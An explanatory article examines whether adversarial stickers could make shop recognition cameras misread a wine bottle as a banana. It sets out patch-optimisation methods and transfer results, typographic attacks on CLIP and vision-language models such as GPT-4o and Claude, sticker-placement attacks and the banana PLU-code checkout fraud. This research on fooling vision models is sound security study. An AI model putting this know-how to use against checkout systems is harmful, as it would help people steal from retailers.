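# Adversarial stickers that make a product recognition system misread a bottle of wine as a banana

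## How a shop camera names a product, and what the wine-and-banana claim says

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area, computed to make a computer-vision model give a wrong output when the pattern is in view. An adversarial sticker is such a patch printed and stuck onto an object. Researchers have tried these patches on general image-recognition models and on models that find road signs or people. In recent years, a few groups have turned to the cameras shops use to recognise goods. In one illustration of the risk, a shopper puts a sticker on a bottle of wine, the shop's system registers the bottle as a banana, and the shopper pays for a banana.

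The wine-and-banana claim involves a camera, a recognition model, a price list and a till. The sticker acts only on the model.

### From picture to label

The camera delivers the picture as a grid of pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. A neural network turns these into a product name through a long series of simple calculations. During training, developers run the network on many labelled pictures and keep changing the numbers that control those calculations, called parameters, until the outputs mostly agree with the labels.

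The simplest recognition model is a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. It works from a closed list of classes, say wine, milk and banana. For each class the network computes a raw number, and a standard formula called softmax converts the raw numbers into class scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For the banana class it reads:

class score of banana = exp(banana) / (exp(wine) + exp(milk) + exp(banana))

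Each name stands for the raw number of that class, and exp(x) is the constant e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. If the raw numbers were 4 for wine, 2 for milk and 1 for banana, the class scores would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the label would be "wine". The highest score, 0.84, would be the classifier's confidence.

Now suppose something in the picture raises banana's raw number from 1 to 5 and leaves the other two unchanged. Banana's class score rises to 0.71 and wine's falls to 0.26, so the label becomes "banana", although wine's raw number is still 4. A pattern can therefore change the label without covering the bottle or making it look less like wine, if it adds enough to another class's raw number.

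A plain classifier always names one of the classes on its list, even for an object that belongs to none of them, and it cannot output "banana" if the developers left bananas off the list. A camera that recognises loose fruit may have no wine class, and a wine shop has little need for a model with a banana class. The claim can therefore hold only in a shop whose model has a banana class. The model also needs a wine class if it is to name the bottle correctly without the sticker.

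### When several products are in view

One label per image is enough for a single apple on a scale. A shopping cart or shelf holds many things, so the usual model there is an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the steps for YOLOv5, a widely used detector that they attacked in a mock shop.

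The network divides the picture into a grid and predicts candidate boxes, each with a position, a width and a height. It gives each box an objectness score, which rates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. It also gives the box a score for each class, assuming the box contains an object. The confidence for a class is its class score multiplied by the objectness score. If a box around the bottle has an objectness score of 0.9 and a class score of 0.8 for wine, the detector reports wine with a confidence of 0.72.

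A detector produces far more boxes than there are objects, so the software removes the extras in two steps. It first discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, which is 25% by default in YOLOv2, an older version of the same detector. It then removes duplicates, since several boxes usually land on the same bottle. It measures how much two boxes overlap by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Where that ratio is high, it keeps only the box with the higher objectness score. Without this second step, known as non-maximum suppression, one bottle could be billed two or three times.

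Faster R-CNN, another common detector, first proposes regions that might contain something and then classifies each one, but its output has the same form of box, label and confidence.

To register as a banana, the bottle needs a high objectness score and a banana score that beats every other class score in the same box. If a sticker pushes the objectness score down to 0.2, even a perfect banana score gives a confidence of only 0.2, so the box falls below a 25% threshold and the bottle disappears from the list of goods. The shop would still lose money, because the shopper would pay nothing for the wine, but the system would have missed the bottle instead of misreading it.

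### From label to price

After the model produces a label, ordinary software looks it up in a price list. Wine has a price per bottle, while bananas usually have a price per kilogram, which the till multiplies by the weight. The lookup itself doesn't use the image or check whether the label is plausible. Different kinds of shop vary a lot in how directly the camera's label leads to a charge.

At many self-checkouts the camera only helps with loose goods. The Czech news report *Pokladna pozná jablko i v igelitovém sáčku* (iDNES.cz) describes such a system at the supermarket chain Albert. A miniature camera above the scale records the shape, colour and texture of an apple or a bread roll, and the software compares them with a database of products. According to the report, the screen offered two to four likely items in a trial, and recognition worked even through a plastic bag. The items are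 only suggestions, so the shopper must still pick the right one, and at staffed tills the cashier confirms it. Albert introduced the system at the staffed tills of its roughly 350 shops before extending it to self-checkouts.

*X-Detect* (Hofman, Giloni and colleagues, 2023) describes a removable camera unit that clips onto an ordinary shopping cart and runs an object detector on whatever the customer puts in. It appeals to retailers because it doesn't require the rebuilding that a fully automated shop does. The cart the researchers built for their tests had two web cameras, which sent frames to a remote server that ran the detector.

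An unmanned store has no cashier and no scanning, so the system works out the bill from what its sensors record. Amazon opened its Amazon Go shops, which work this way, in 2018. Early designs combined ordinary colour cameras with depth cameras and weight sensors, which made them expensive to install. According to Na and colleagues, Amazon replaced the depth cameras and weight sensors with colour cameras in 2023, and other companies have made similar changes to save money. As a shop removes sensors, the bill depends more on the label the detector gives each product.

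Cameras also serve as a check on the customer. Fujitsu (January 2019) announced a system that checks scanned barcodes against the items at the self-checkout, where it estimated losses at around double those of staffed tills. The business is still growing. Retail Times' *Scandit enters loss prevention market with Self-Checkout (SCO) solution* (September 2026) reported a similar product. In these systems, the customer's scan or entry sets the price, and the camera's label can only flag that price as possibly wrong.

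### Why a banana

Bananas were well known as a tool for self-checkout fraud before anyone brought adversarial patches into it. Supermarkets identify loose produce by a short number called a PLU (price look-up) code, which for ordinary bananas is 4011, as 24tv.ua's *Не лише для каси* explains. A dishonest customer puts something expensive on the scale, skips its barcode and keys in the code for bananas. A till without a camera can't detect the switch because it receives only a code and a weight. A full bottle of wine weighs perhaps 1.3 kilograms, so at an assumed banana price of €1.50 per kilogram it would cost about €2.

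A second Fujitsu document, a case study from March 2019, lists customers who weigh consumer electronics as fruit or vegetables among the worst examples. It does not single out bananas, but Fujitsu's undated product page, *Cashier Fraud Monitoring*, lists "banana tricks" alongside missed scans as a growing source of loss.

The old trick of entering a bottle as bananas needs no sticker and no knowledge of machine learning, but it suggests why somebody might want a sticker that makes a camera misread a bottle as a banana in particular. If a camera checks the item on the scale against what the customer keyed in, a bottle entered as bananas sets off an alert unless the camera also labels it "banana". This is an inference from how such checks work, and no reported theft combines the two methods.

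### Where the example comes from

A search that included material from Fujitsu and Ben-Gurion University in Israel found no demonstration with exactly these two products. The nearest match is the paper by Hofman and colleagues, who work at those two institutions. To motivate the defence they propose, their introduction describes a hypothetical customer who sticks a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the detector labels it as a cheaper carton of milk. A revised version, *X-Detect* (2024), published in the journal *Machine Learning*, still uses the carton of milk.

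Bananas appear later in the same paper, in a separate test. The team computed two patches, one with "Banana" and one with "Apple" as its target class, the wrong label the attacker wants. They pasted the patches digitally into 100 pictures from four classes (banana, apple, orange and pizza) in COCO, a standard public collection of photographs of everyday objects. This tested whether a patch can make a detector output "banana", but the objects under attack were not bottles and the patches were not printed. The team's trials with printed patches, in the cart, used other images and other products, and the paper reports no wine-and-banana pair among them.

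Fujitsu announced a joint research centre with Ben-Gurion University in November 2021. A year later, a Fujitsu press release listed self-checkout among the intended uses for technology that protects object detectors from attack. A Fujitsu profile of one of its security engineers also lists a 2022 announcement about defending fraud-detecting checkout AI against adversarial patches, but the profile names no products. A demonstration with wine and a banana could have accompanied that announcement, though nothing in the profile or the press release points to one.

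Other well-known demonstrations use different objects. In the one that made patches famous, which Gizmodo covered, researchers at Google laid a sticker beside a banana and a classifier changed its answer from "banana" to "toaster". In *AntiStyler*, a newer defence from the Ben-Gurion and Fujitsu group, Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues use the example of a giraffe that a detector labels as a dog. The wine-and-banana version may combine the hypothetical wine bottle with the older checkout trick, but that is a guess. The example is best treated as an illustration whose truth depends on evidence from similar cases.

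### Five claims in one

The sentence "a sticker can make a bottle of wine register as a banana" contains several claims, and an experiment can support one of them without testing the others.

1. A printed pattern causes the error. The computed pattern has to do the work, which rules out a sticker that merely covers the wine's own label or carries another product's barcode. A fair test compares it with a plain or random sticker of the same size in the same place, because models also make mistakes unprompted.

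2. The label changes to the one that the attacker chose. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, including that of a dearer wine. Hofman and colleagues allowed something in between and counted an attack as successful if the new label was the target class or fell within a chosen group, such as cheap products. A thief would be content with that. The claim as worded is stricter and needs "banana".

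3. The effect holds in front of a real camera. Software can paste a patch into a picture with every pixel intact. A printer changes the colours, and after that the shop's lighting, the curve of the glass and the customer's hand change what reaches the lens.

4. It works on a model that the attacker does not own. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's parameters and its gradients, which show for each pixel how a small change would move a class score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most see the model's outputs. A shopper is normally in the black-box position and may see nothing except a product name on a screen. The difference shows up in *APRICOT* (2020), a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places: the patches could make detectors report the chosen category in white-box settings, but only sometimes in black-box ones.

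5. The customer pays the wrong price. Here the thing to count is purchases, whereas most experiments count images, video frames or whole videos. At a till like Albert's, a wrong suggestion costs the shop nothing until somebody selects it, and in other shops a barcode or a weight reading may contradict the camera before the customer pays.

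## What an adversarial patch is, and why a small pattern can decide the label

A sticker reaches the model only as pixels. Where it covers the bottle, its colours replace the bottle's, and the rest of the picture stays the same. As a formula:

x' = (1 − M) * x + M * p

Here x is the original picture, p is the pattern and x' is the picture that the model receives. M is the mask, a grid the same size as the picture with a 1 wherever the patch lies and a 0 everywhere else, and the star stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. With colour values between 0 and 1, a bottle pixel with a red value of 0.3 keeps that value if it lies outside the patch. If it lies inside, and the pattern's red value there is 0.9, the result is 0 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the pattern completely replaces the bottle at that pixel. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to define an attacker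 who may choose any colours, but only within one small region.

Older attacks, by contrast, could change every pixel in the picture, but only too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker set a maximum change, for instance 8/255 of the colour range (about 3%), and searched within that limit for the version of the picture that scored highest for the target class. The resulting changes normally worked only on that picture, and somebody had to make them before the model received it. A shopper can put a sticker on a bottle but has no access to the camera's video feed.

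The maker of a sticker doesn't know exactly what picture it will end up in. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, therefore searched for a single pattern that does well on average. With "banana" as the target class, their objective is to find the p that maximises

average over x, l and t of log Pr(banana | A(p, x, l, t))

Here x runs over a collection of photographs, l over positions in the picture, and t over rotations and changes of size. A is the operation that turns and resizes the pattern and pastes it in at position l, and Pr is the class score for banana on the result. Averaging over t is a form of expectation over transformation, which matters most when the patch is used in the physical world. The logarithm gives failures more weight than successes. A banana score of 0.98 adds −0.02 to the average and a score of 0.01 adds −4.6, so the average can rise most through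 better scores on the pictures where the pattern still fails.

### One step of the search

The search can start from random colours and improves the pattern in many small steps. In each step, the program pastes the current pattern into some photographs and runs them through the model (the forward pass) to get the banana scores. It then works backwards through the network's calculations to get the gradient of those scores with respect to each colour value in the pattern.

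Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the parameters. Here the parameters and the photograph around the patch stay fixed. The program changes only the patch's colour values, moving each one slightly in the direction that raises the target label's score. It then clips any value outside the valid range, so that a red value of 1.04 becomes 1, and begins the next step.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, ran 10,000 such steps with a step size of 2/255 of the colour range. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, stop as soon as the model's confidence in the target class reaches a set level. Both teams fitted each patch to a single picture, which is much easier than finding a universal patch. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the difference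 on simulated aerial pictures. They put patterns on vehicle roofs that should make a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, miss the vehicle. A pattern computed for one picture removed on average 47.0% of the vehicle pixels outside the area it covered, while patterns that had to work on every vehicle removed at most 6.5%. A shopper's sticker would have to be closer to the universal kind, since nobody can predict the exact picture the camera will take of the bottle.

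### The toaster patch of 2017

*ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a public set of test patches, credits Brown and colleagues with the first universal patch attack, which was designed to work in any scene. Other researchers had already fooled models with printed glasses and stickers on stop signs, but they designed those patterns for one wearer's face or one kind of object.

The target class was "toaster". The team used five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They made one kind of patch using a single model and tested it on that same model. They made a second kind using all five models and tested it on all five. For the black-box test, they made a patch using four models and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they used an ordinary picture of a toaster. They pasted each of these into 400 random test images at random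 positions, repeated this for a range of sizes, and counted how often the label became "toaster".

The paper gives success rates only as curves against patch size. A blog summary, also called *Adversarial patch* (2018), describes the white-box patches as very successful even when they cover 10% of the image. The picture of a real toaster was much worse at producing the "toaster" label. This control matters because a classifier that reports "toaster" when somebody adds a toaster to the scene isn't making a strange mistake.

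A patch that has to work on any picture, in any position and against an unknown model must be fairly large. Brown and colleagues contrast it with an experiment in which the attacker knew the model and tailored the change to each picture. There, changing one pixel of a 32-by-32 picture was enough to give most pictures some wrong label. Brown and colleagues also found that a patch disguised with tie-dye colours and the outline of a peace sign kept much of its effect, at least at larger sizes.

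The team printed the patch made using all five models on a standard colour printer. VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the printed patch near the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view. This was a white-box attack because VGG16 was one of the five models used to make the patch. The printed patch also had some effect on Demitasse, a third-party recognition app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The paper gives no success rate for printed patches, so it shows that the effect can survive printing but not how often it does.

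### How a small area outweighs a bottle

A classifier with two classes might give a picture of a bottle raw numbers of 8 for wine and 2 for banana. By the softmax formula, the class score for wine is exp(8) / (exp(8) + exp(2)), or about 99.8%. If a patch adds 9 to the raw number for banana and subtracts 1 from the one for wine, banana rises to 11 and wine falls to 7. The class score for banana is then exp(11) / (exp(11) + exp(7)), or about 98%.

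The label and its confidence depend only on the gap between the raw numbers. The gap was 6 in favour of wine, and the patch moved it by 10. Moving it by 5 would have left the label at "wine" with a confidence of 73%, and moving it by 7 would have produced "banana" with the same confidence. A gap of only 6 was enough to give "wine" a confidence of 99.8%, so a label with very high confidence can still be easy to change.

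Xiang and colleagues examined how a patch causes such a shift in ResNet-50, a convolutional network that passes small filters over the picture, layer after layer. The result is a coarse grid of positions, each with evidence from one part of the picture. One can compute separate raw numbers for each position, and their average gives the raw numbers for the whole picture.

A position's receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect it. In ResNet-50 it measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole picture at the common input size of 224 by 224. A patch in one corner can therefore affect positions across much of the grid, although its influence on a position is weak when it lies far from the centre of that position's receptive field.

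The team put patches covering 3% of the pixels into 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The share of positions that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the label for the whole picture was wrong 99.9% of the time. On a simpler ten-class version of ImageNet, the share rose from 15.3% to 56.4%, and 99.1% of the labels were wrong. The patches also tended to produce extremely high values for the wrong class, and a plain average has no protection against them.

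The wine example can be spread over such a grid. Suppose there are 48 positions, each scoring 8 for wine and 2 for banana, and the patch affects 12 of them. If it raises banana from 2 to 38 and lowers wine from 8 to 4 at those 12, the averages across the grid become 11 for banana and 7 for wine. The label is then "banana", even though the other 36 positions still score higher for wine.

### Why such patterns exist at all

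Large receptive fields and averaging explain how a local effect spreads, but not why some arrangement of colours can push the banana number to 38. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) surveyed 94 attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* and found no consensus on the causes of adversarial effects in general. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

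Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's effect to the way the network is trained. A photograph may contain several objects, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn which object is the most prominent, or salient. They argue that the patch is far more salient to the network than any real object. This is consistent with how poorly the toaster picture worked and with the sticker working without touching the banana. But without an independent measure of salience, calling the patch "salient" adds little to the observation that it produces a high class score.

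Heat maps, which mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, are one such measure, and they only partly support the idea. Gu and colleagues attacked networks with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the picture. In DeiT-small, a transformer (a newer type of network, described below), the most sensitive pixel for the wrong label lay inside the patch in 9.63% of cases, far more than chance. In ResNet-50 the figure was 0.25%, below chance, although the patches fooled that network too. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes universal patches trained both to produce the target class and to keep the heat map from highlighting the patch. If a patch can change the label without being highlighted, then either it doesn't need to be salient or heat maps measure salience poorly.

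Brown and colleagues also predicted that, in models that label the parts of a picture separately, a toaster patch would be labelled as a toaster and leave the other labels unchanged. The vehicle experiment goes against this, at least for patterns fitted to one picture, because those patterns removed the vehicle label from nearly half of the vehicle pixels they did not cover.

Another explanation is that networks rely on surface texture, which would make them easy to fool with a patch that is dense and colourful and often has no clear outline. Geirhos and colleagues made this plausible with artificial pictures that combined, for example, the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to go by the texture, and people by the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture in these pictures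 also filled the background and brought small pieces of outline with it, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up small shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. With modern training, the same network kept 62%. If this is right, a patch may work more through small, closely packed edges and shapes than through texture. However, the team did not test patches. A photograph of a toaster also has textures and small shapes, so neither explanation shows why the computed pattern does so much better than the photograph.

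Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but are brittle and make no sense to people. In their main experiment, they altered pictures slightly so that a network gave a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network did well on ordinary pictures, so the faint alterations must have carried information about the classes. On this view, a banana patch contains a strong version of the patterns the network uses to recognise bananas.

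Researchers disagree about how far this goes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that such features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of them may be small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That would fit the toaster patch, in which a person can make out something like a toaster. Other adversarial pictures seem to involve no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of trained parameters.

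A patch made of real banana features has a fair chance of working on other models that learned from similar pictures, but a patch that exploits a weakness in one model's parameters would probably fail on them. Most of this research deals with faint changes to whole pictures, so its conclusions may not apply to patches.

The oldest of these ideas, from Goodfellow and colleagues, does not depend on special features. Guesmi and colleagues illustrate it with a small linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Changing each input by 0.5 in the right direction raises the score of one class from 12% to 82%. The small effects of these changes add up, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values that can be changed.

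The same sum applies to a patch, which changes fewer pixels by larger amounts. Changing 3% of the pixels by the full colour range adds up to the same total as changing every pixel by 3% of that range. In a linear model with evenly spread weights, both would shift the raw numbers about equally. But networks are close to linear only for small changes, so the search for a patch has to recompute the gradient at every step. A strictly linear model also has a separate weight for each position, so a patch would generally lose its effect when moved. The toaster patch worked at random positions, probably because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere.

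### Convolutional networks and transformers

Many newer image recognition models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and calculate in each layer how strongly each square should draw on every other. This mechanism, called attention, lets an adversarial patch influence distant parts of the picture from the first layer on. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether transformers are easier or harder to fool, largely because they tested different things.

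In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted ten patches from *ImageNet-Patch* into 5,000 pictures and tested ten classifiers on them. *ImageNet-Patch* had computed the patches using three of those classifiers.

| Model | Type | Used to compute the patches | Attack success rate (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | convolutional | yes | 58.00% |
| ResNet-18 | convolutional | yes | 46.11% |
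| AlexNet | convolutional | yes | 26.26% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | no | 11.74% |
| GoogLeNet | convolutional | no | 10.93% |
| Xception | convolutional | no | 8.33% |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | no | 7.04% |
| MobileNet-V2 | convolutional | no | 4.49% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | no | 0.71% |
| Swin-Tiny | transformer | no | 0.67% |

All three models used to make the patches were convolutional, so the very low success rates against transformers measure how well the patches transfer to other models. The five convolutional networks not used to make the patches also held up fairly well. Image noise made every model easier to fool, raising the patches' success rate to 30.34% for ResNet-50 and 10.75% for Swin-Tiny.

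Gu and colleagues gave the attacker full access and got the opposite ranking. They paired transformers with convolutional networks of similar size and trained both the same way. An adversarial patch over one of an image's 196 squares fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. With two squares, the figures were 95.4% and 59.3%. Random corruption in 96 squares reversed the ranking, with DeiT-small wrong on 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 on 18.2%. The researchers think attention can discount a damaged square, but an attacker can compute a square that attracts attention.

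Patches worked about equally well anywhere in the picture on the transformers, but best near the centre on the convolutional networks. These attacks were untargeted, and the team lined up the patches exactly with the transformer's squares, which would rarely happen with a sticker on a moving bottle. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) also attributes patch vulnerability to attention, having found that segmentation models with wider receptive fields were more vulnerable.

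Training may matter as much as the type of network. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues, which found no real difference in adversarial robustness between a convolutional network and a transformer when both had the same training recipe. The attacks in that study included texture patches.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found large differences among transformers alone. They adapted four models of the same basic design to decide whether a picture contained a person. Depending on their earlier training, the patched models missed the person in anywhere from 40.04% of images, for a model first trained on the larger version of ImageNet, to 99.97%, for one first trained without labels. The patches were 30% to 60% of the image size, so some of the errors may come from hiding the person. The team presents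 the results as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but their method section describes a separate optimisation for each model, so the technique may have carried over rather than the finished patches.

Success rates vary just as widely among convolutional networks. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, universal patches limited to printable colours succeeded on 77.5% of vehicles against one convolutional segmentation model and 21.3% against another. When a convolutional network and a transformer had the same final stage, the rates were 6.0% and 3.5%, respectively.

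YOLOv5, the detector in Na and colleagues' mock shop, is convolutional. Replacing such a model with a transformer would probably make patches computed on other convolutional networks less effective, but the white-box results give little reason to expect protection against a patch computed on the transformer itself.

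## Other stickers that mislead a camera, and how they differ from a patch

A sticker can mislead a shop's system without a computed pattern. It can hide the wine's label, show a photograph of a banana, carry the word "banana" or bear another product's barcode. Any of these could cost the shop as much as an adversarial patch, but each works differently, so a measure that stops one may not stop another. Two published attacks are more similar to a patch. One puts ordinary stickers in carefully chosen places, and the other puts small printed dots on the camera lens.

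### Covering the label

A blank sticker over the front of a bottle removes evidence for wine and adds hardly any for banana. The classifier in the earlier example gave a bottle raw numbers of 8 for wine and 2 for banana. If the sticker lowers the wine number to 3, the classifier still labels the bottle "wine", but with only 73% confidence. If vinegar is also one of the classes and gets a 4 because of the bottle's shape, the label becomes "vinegar". Researchers call this kind of covering occlusion. It can succeed as an untargeted attack, but the wrong label will probably be a similar-looking product.

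A sticker with random noise covers just as much and adds edges and colours that might by chance raise the model's score for some class. Neither sticker is an adversarial patch, because nobody chose the colours for their effect on a model. Na and colleagues used random noise as a control in their mock shop.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects with a handwritten sticky note beside each one, then digitally painted over the writing. With the blank notes in view, the large vision-language models they tested identified 97% to 99% of the objects. This shows only that a blank note beside an object is not much of a distraction.

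### A photograph or a barcode

A photograph of a banana stuck on a bottle contains the real features of a banana, so a model that outputs "banana" has recognised something that is there. A classifier's answer depends largely on how much of the camera's image the photograph fills, and in the 2017 experiment an ordinary picture of a toaster did poorly at making the classifier output "toaster". An object detector may also draw separate boxes around the bottle and the photograph, in which case the customer would be charged for both the wine and a banana.

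Face recognition had this problem early. *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) reports that the first attacks on it used printed photographs of faces and three-dimensional masks. Many systems now check for a live person by looking for blinking, mouth movements, depth or skin texture. Products don't blink or move their mouths, so a shop could use only depth and texture, and shops that have switched to plain colour cameras no longer measure depth directly.

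A swapped barcode is a valid code on the wrong product. The bars encode a product number according to a published standard, and the scanner decodes it correctly without image recognition. The swap works at a till that relies on scanning but has no effect in a store that identifies goods by their appearance. Checking systems like Fujitsu's are meant to catch such swaps.

### The written word

The meaning of the word "banana" on a sticker can affect a model only if the model connects pictures with language. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) describes how it works. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the web, so that matching pairs would get similar lists. To classify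 a picture, the user supplies captions such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a wine bottle", and the label is the caption whose list is most similar to the picture's.

Written words in a picture also affect the labels a recognition system gives it. OpenAI found individual units in CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name, such as a spider and the word "spider". Another unit responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and placing dollar signs over a picture of a dog could make CLIP label it a piggy bank.

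In the most famous case, CLIP recognised an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note reading "iPod", as The Decoder reported. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) gives numbers for a similar case, in which a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". OpenAI called these typographic attacks and noted that, unlike an adversarial patch, they require only pen and paper.

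*Pixels still beat text* (Fort, March 2021) compared the two kinds of attack directly. Fort pasted handwritten class names onto the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With the correct word on every picture, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A wrong word usually changed CLIP's label to that word. But computed pixel changes, too small to notice easily, could then change the label again to a third class.

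Fort also limited the computed changes to the sticker itself, so that a note reading "deer" carried faint changes meant to push CLIP towards "automobile". When he moved such notes to other pictures, CLIP went back to naming the object actually shown, rather than the written word or the target class. The changes worked only on the picture for which he had computed them, and they also weakened the effect of the word. Fort argues that a plain word sticker should not count as a traditional adversarial attack. It is not a patch as defined here either, because nobody computes the word "banana" against a model.

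Westerhoff and colleagues tested such notes on later models, using 1,162 photographs that showed 660 kinds of object and 206 misleading words. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One of OpenAI's own CLIP models fell from 99.22% to 33.85%, below the 50% that guessing would give, because it usually chose the written word. Models of the same design scored from 68.39% to 91.82%, depending on their training data. Larger notes lowered accuracy more than smaller ones.

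Large vision-language models, which combine a picture network with a language model and answer questions in text, were also vulnerable. Six of the twelve in the study lost more than 26 points. Models with a larger language model tended to lose less. The 13-billion-parameter version of the open model LLaVA lost about 41 points, and the 34-billion-parameter version lost about 14. GPT-4o fell only from 99.48% to 96.82% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.31% to 91.13%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini lost about 15 points.

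Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four more models on these photographs and on two harder collections, SceneTAP and SELF. In SceneTAP, a program plans the misleading text and its position to fit the scene. In SELF, a vision-language model writes misleading text for each picture. The figures are the share of questions the models answered correctly with the misleading text in place.

| Model | Handwritten notes | Text planned to fit the scene | Text written by a model |
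|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

Some of these errors would have occurred without any added text. Still, a simple note hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini, while more elaborate text often misled it. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the largest models of late 2026.

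Lu and colleagues also tested why the added text misleads models. On 600 attacked pictures, two models averaged 57.08% accuracy, compared with 88.92% on the clean versions. Blurring, shrinking or slightly rotating the text, lowering its contrast or changing the font raised accuracy only to 64.64%. Deleting the text, scrambling it or replacing it with a vaguer word raised accuracy to 86.57%, which suggests that the harm comes mainly from what the text means. In a second experiment, replacement words unrelated to the question did little damage. A checkout model has to decide which product it sees, so a sticker reading "banana" would probably mislead it more than one reading "special offer".

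Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) come closer to a computed attack in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*. They used CLIP to measure the similarity between text and picture and chose words on that basis, which raised success rates by 21% over randomly chosen words. The chosen word still works through its meaning, however, and someone who needs the label "banana" has far fewer words to choose from.

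A wrong label of this kind can lead to a wrong action. Iranmanesh and Liu put stickers bearing the name of the wanted object into simulated homes, where a robot had to fetch it. They counted only the 59 of 1,199 tasks in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the sticker. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of these, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object. But they had to add CLIP to the robot's software for the experiment, because they judged that its original object detector would not respond to written words.

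The same distinction applies to shops. YOLOv5, the detector in the mock shop, learns from labelled pictures and has no text network. It can learn the look of a printed brand name as a shape, but its training would not teach it to connect the word "banana" with the fruit, since loose bananas rarely have the word written on them. A retailer might prefer a model like CLIP because adding a product takes only a new caption, not new training, but a handwritten word could then mislead the system. The words on a wine label may help the model give the right answer, though, as the correct words did in Fort's test.

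### An ordinary sticker in a computed place

Wei and colleagues used small decorative stickers of the kind people already own. An attacker making a patch usually fixes its position with the mask M and searches for the pattern p. Wei and colleagues instead fixed p and searched for the best position and rotation.

The attack program started with 120 random combinations of position and angle. For each one, it pasted the sticker into the picture digitally and recorded the model's scores. It kept the combinations that most lowered the score of the right answer, then produced new ones by mixing those and by slightly moving the best ones. It repeated this for up to 30 rounds. This black-box attack usually took several hundred queries per picture.

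The main tests were on face recognition, using stickers that left the eyes and mouth uncovered. The untargeted attack succeeded on 42.74% to 81.78% of images, depending on the sticker, the model and the photo collection. The targeted attack succeeded on 29.50% to 51.11%, but the target was always the person the model already ranked second. The equivalent target for a bottle of wine would be something like another bottle rather than a banana.

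For one sticker and one model, the team also tried every permitted position at 30 angles. This succeeded on 79.52% of faces, against 76.26% for the faster search, so on about a fifth of the faces no permitted position worked for that sticker. A computed pattern doesn't have this limit, because the search can also change the colours.

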